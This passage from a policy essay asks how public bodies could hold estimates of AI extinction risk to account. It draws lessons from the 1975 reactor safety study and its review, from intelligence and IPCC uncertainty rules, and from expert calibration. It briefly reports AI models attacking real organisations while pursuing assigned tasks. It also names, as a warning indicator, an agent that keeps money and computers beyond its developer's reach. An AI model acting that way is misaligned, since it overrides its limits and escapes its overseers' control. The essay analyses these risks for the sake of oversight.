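The 42% also has a weakness, because there is overlap between the three claims that might make an AI harmless. For example, an AI that became morally good would be unlikely to try to conquer the universe. If the claims overlapped completely, the chance of a harmful AI would be 75% instead of 51%, and the total would be about 53%.

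### Gowers's layers of argument

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, works through the question in words. He sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains people's first thoughts about a subject, the next contains the standard replies, and the third contains answers to those replies. He writes that until recently his own doubts about extinction all came from the bottom layer.

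Gowers's main argument in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he thought it unclear whether AI has any. Robins considered a similar doubt and gave it a 2% chance of being right, because developers train AI by giving it something to maximise. The incidents of 2026 support a further reply, since Anthropic's models attacked real organisations while doing what they took to be their assigned task. Someone who still holds Gowers's old view could answer that carrying out a task recklessly is very different from planning to kill everyone. This argument is better than the original because it takes the replies into account.

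Gowers writes that he is far too uncertain about how likely extinction is to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he hopes to nudge a few readers towards taking the problem seriously. He points out that lowering the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety, although he is less worried than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

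He is frank about why he had avoided the subject. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it. A wish to avoid such a duty could lower other people's estimates too, and no calculation would show it.

### Live debate as a test

Gowers had put his 2025 argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never published. He thinks this was probably because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky, though there were also problems with the sound. If organisers publish only the conversations that go well, they will make the arguments on both sides look better than they are.

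Debate has an advantage over an essay because an opponent can pick the weakest step and keep asking about it. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira presents a June 2026 event designed to do this. He defended three claims: that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that people will not align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly outcome. Audience members challenged him one at a time on each claim, and the rest voted on when to replace the challenger.

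Dividing the case into three claims makes it harder for either side to change the subject. But an audience can vote a challenger out for being slow or dull as easily as for being wrong. Explaining why two steps are not independent takes several minutes and some arithmetic, and a confident speaker with a memorable line may persuade the audience first. In *AI doom with Claire Berlinski*, the aim was to put the argument in a form that people could pass on quickly, so that "the light goes on". This is a reasonable aim for a campaign, but a short version has to leave out most of the conditions an estimate depends on.

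Audience votes on who won a debate are weak evidence too. In the podcast episode *The Doom Cartel*, LastAir, Hex and colleagues recall a 2023 public debate after which the audience moved away from the side warning of extinction. The shift measures persuasion on one evening, and it is affected by how the audience was split beforehand. A side that starts with two thirds of the audience has twice as many supporters to lose as opponents to win over.

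Robins's debate with Shapira gave him a list of claims, and the more useful step came afterwards, when he wrote down what he believed about each one and why. Within a day of publication, readers had found the cap his discounts imposed. A government official had also advised him to ignore officials' apparent calm, because the official thought they knew much less about new risks than Robins supposed.

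## How could public bodies hold risk judgements to account?

Robins's readers could correct him because he had shown his reasoning. Advisers who tell a minister that a risk is low seldom show as much, and usually nobody requires them to. Other fields have dealt with contested risk judgements for decades. The closest parallel is from 1975, when an official American finding held that nuclear power was very safe and outsiders then audited that finding.

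### The 1975 reactor safety study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of what a major reactor accident could do. The consequences looked alarming, but the study had no realistic probabilities for them. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some of the experts consulted refused to give a number because it would suggest that the probability could be known. A 1965 update estimated even worse consequences because reactors had grown, and the AEC did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the agency refused but promised a new study.

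Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the new study, which took three years and about $4 million. His team used *event trees*, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and trace what could follow, and *fault trees*, which start from a failed system and work back to its possible causes. The team then estimated the probability of each path from data on how often pumps, valves and operators fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

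The team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, it expected an accident to kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, the same as its figure for a meteor killing that many in an American population centre. It estimated an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The team thought its accident probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

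### What the Lewis review found

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study from outside government. That year, Congressman Morris Udall asked for an independent group to rewrite the study's executive summary, which he thought misleading. The NRC instead appointed a panel of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. The panel included past critics and defenders of the study, and people new to the dispute.

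Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked him whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure whether they were.

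One reason was *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, as when a fire burns through their cables. The panel did not believe that Rasmussen's team had accounted for such failures properly. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which made its estimates too high, and nobody could tell which error was larger.

The panel also found plain mistakes. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975, the last four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. Rasmussen's team treated this as a random failure with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just used up a full tank in 250 miles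 has about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

Outsiders had struggled to find such mistakes because the calculations were extremely hard to follow. Most policymakers read only the executive summary, which in the panel's view played down both the uncertainty and the possible consequences. The panel still endorsed the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare types of accident.

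In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable. It told staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study. Ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The accident was some evidence that the risk was higher than estimated, but a single accident did not prove the estimate wrong. The panel had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. If the core-melt figure was correct, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 1.5%, or 7% at the top of the study's range. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were 13 times too small. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of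 the panel, said four decades later that the frequencies were "more or less right".

An estimate can therefore be roughly right but stated with far more certainty than the evidence supports. The study's details also proved more useful than its overall estimate. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators most. The panel complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities accordingly, and the later accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak.

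Rasmussen could draw on engineers' records of thousands of pumps and valves, but anyone estimating the risk from AI has no comparable records for the steps towards an AI takeover. An uncertainty range of a factor of five in either direction would therefore be hard to defend for AI, whether the central figure was 0.1% or 20%.

### Rules for climate scientists and intelligence analysts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, separates two things that the reactor study combined. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome. *Confidence*, rated from very low to very high, describes how well supported a finding is, which the IPCC's *Technical Summary* says depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Like the CSET brief's two questions about evidence, the confidence scale shows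 how much support a probability has.

The IPCC needed common rules for expressing uncertainty because its teams had used different ones. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) records that in its previous assessment the physical scientists had relied mainly on likelihood, while the group studying the effects of climate change had mixed likelihood with confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tried to make the treatment consistent in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, but author teams still interpreted the relationship between likelihood and confidence differently.

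US intelligence agencies tightened their rules after the mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons, which had stated confidence levels without explaining them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, requires analysts to:

- describe their sources, including possible bias;
- separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong;
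- assess alternative explanations, especially where an unlikely event would have large effects;
- acknowledge important contrary information;
- name, where appropriate, *indicators* that would change the judgement;
- explain whether the judgement has changed since the last one.

The directive also assigns fixed probability ranges to likelihood terms. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, and "remote" means 1 to 5%. It bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers had confused the two. The scale would need changing for AI because it has no term for probabilities below 1%, where much of the disagreement lies, so an adviser would have to give a number.

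However, likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. Researchers at the National Intelligence University say it would be nonsensical for an analyst to forecast that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then admit to low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. An adviser who puts AI catastrophe at 0.01% with low confidence has the same problem, since giving that figure means being almost certain that it won't happen. To defend the figure, the adviser would need a good reason to start from a very low base rate.

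### Testing the experts

Neither set of rules shows whose judgement deserves more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding this by testing the experts. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the expert. For each question she gives a low, a middle and a high value. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

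If an expert answers 20 questions and judges her own uncertainty well, about one true answer should fall below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose results are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83. An overconfident colleague whose ranges are too narrow might get 4, 6, 6 and 4, which scores 0.006. The method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the colleague's second score is twice the first expert's, her judgement receives about a seventieth as much weight. The analyst can also set a cut-off below which an expert's answers get no weight.

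For AI, the calibration questions might cover how often past safety rules failed, or how long regulators took to respond to accidents. The answers would expose experts who are too sure of themselves, whichever side they are on. They would be a weaker test of judgements about extinction, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to long-run worry. Lewis and colleagues noted that final racetrack odds match the results very well over time because the people who set them know racing so well, but nobody has that kind of experience of AI catastrophes.

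### A disclosure standard and two trials

A public body could adapt these rules into a one-page statement to accompany any published estimate of AI risk. The statement would give the event and its probability, the date, the assumptions, the main argument, the strongest evidence against it, what would change the author's mind, and the author's interests. The reactor study also shows that the argument must be short and clear enough for an outsider to check.

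The table applies this standard to Ball's essay and to Evan Hubinger's September post, as quoted in the press. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate and his doubts about Anthropic's plans. The British radio station Gaydio reports his remarks on current models and on AI that builds smarter AI.

| Item | Ball's essay | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Event and probability | Partly: AI eradicating or enslaving humanity is "highly unlikely" | Yes: AI kills all humans, above 10% |
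| Date | No | Yes: within the next decade |
| Assumptions | Yes: his definition of intelligence, and machines that exceed people by it, probably within a decade | Partly: AI improves itself into a superintelligence, but nothing on what governments do |
| Main argument | Yes, at length | Partly: no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and self-improvement is coming faster than expected |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Partly: later models may be harder to align, but nothing on takeover by ordinary means | Partly: the risk from present models is low |
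| What would change his mind | Partly: AI that could master molecular nanoengineering overnight | No |
| Interests | Partly: his techno-optimism and a former employer, but not who pays him now | Partly: his employer, but not any shares |

Ball and Hubinger each supply two items in full and four in part, and omit one. Readers can examine Ball's argument, but it comes with no forecast they can score. Hubinger gives a clear forecast with very little argument. The comparison is a little unfair to Hubinger, who was writing a social media post rather than an essay.

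Ball's missing number matters because "highly unlikely" can be read in very different ways. ICD 203 doesn't define the phrase, but its closest terms, "very unlikely" and "highly improbable", mean 5 to 20%. On that reading, he and Hubinger could agree. Ball almost certainly means something much lower, but a legislator who has only the essay can't tell whether he means 3% or one in a million. Hubinger's ">10%" is nearly as imprecise, since it sets no upper limit.

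The essay's condition for supporting a ban is also a poor indicator. If an AI had mastered nanoengineering overnight, it would probably be too late to pass a law. A useful indicator has to appear before the harm. One example is an agent that keeps its own money and computers out of its developer's reach. Hubinger could name an indicator that would *lower* his estimate, such as an alignment plan that critics outside Anthropic had examined and accepted.

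### Interests on both sides

The US Atomic Energy Commission had an obvious interest in judging nuclear power safe, and Congress abolished it in 1974 because its promotional and regulatory duties conflicted. People who estimate AI risk have interests too. Officials have earlier decisions to defend, a think tank with industry donors may lose money if it calls for strict rules, and an institute funded by safety philanthropy may lose money if it concludes that the danger is small.

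Working for an AI company can give someone an incentive to judge the risk high and an incentive to judge it low. Hubinger leads a safety team whose work matters more if the danger is great, but his employer would lose a lot if governments stopped development. Briefly's description of him as a *former* employee was wrong and would mislead readers about his position. Ball once worked in the Trump White House, but he says in his essay that he had recently opposed some of the government's actions towards the AI industry. Where someone has worked doesn't reliably predict what they will conclude.

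Anyone can check where a report's citations come from. Talking Points Memo's column *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* (October 2026) traced those in a RAND report on AI risk overwhelmingly to Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the institutes around them. The columnist distrusts this group but could not say who the reliable narrators are, and still thought the report's main recommendations sensible. Shared origins are a good reason to treat many citations as closer to one source, but they don't show that the source is wrong.

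Disclosing interests helps readers decide which claims to check first, but someone still has to check them. The people who pointed out that the valves at Browns Ferry ran out of air were right, regardless of who was paying them. Almost everyone who knows a lot about AI has some stake in it, so a public body would probably do better to appoint a panel whose members have opposing interests, as the NRC did, than to look for experts with no stake.

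### What outside auditors could add

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear how much the auditors will examine.

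At best, audits could supply facts for which outsiders now have to take the companies' word: whether a company monitors its agents as it claims, how many serious incidents it has found, and how many runs it searched to find them. Auditors might also see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in October. This information would test both Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that ordinary controls work and the premise of those who are more concerned, that developers cannot reliably control what their systems do.

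Auditors can inspect only models that already exist. A company could pass every check by following procedures that might still fail against a much more capable system. Audits of six American companies also could not show what foreign developers are doing or whether governments would act in time. Even a good audit could therefore change only one or two steps in an estimate of extinction risk.

The audits will also add nothing to the public evidence if they stay private. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Companies can also refuse voluntary access. Gaydio cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release.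 The NRC also chose its own reviewers, but it did so under pressure from Congress, included known critics and published the result.

### What the rules would cost

If a form asks for a number, people will give one even when they have no good basis for it. The National Intelligence University's researchers report a similar complaint about confidence levels, which critics say give a false sense of precision. Allowing ranges and rounded figures would help. An adviser who writes "between 0.01% and 3%" tells a minister more than one who writes 0.17%, because the range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

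Some careful experts would rather not give a probability, and those who refused to in 1957 had a reasonable objection. If a public body listens only to experts who give one, it will hear mostly from confident people. It could let experts leave the probability blank on its form, provided they answer the other questions.

The most likely failure is that people comply without thinking. Intelligence analysts appear to choose "moderate" confidence for most products, which gives their readers almost no information. When the NRC published the reactor study, it said it had carefully considered all of the more than 1,800 pages of comments it had received, but the Lewis panel found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some of the best ones. To prevent this kind of failure, ICD 203 requires each agency to review its own work against the standards and report the results every year. A legislature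 could do something similar by having critics check a few randomly chosen risk statements each year and publishing what they find.
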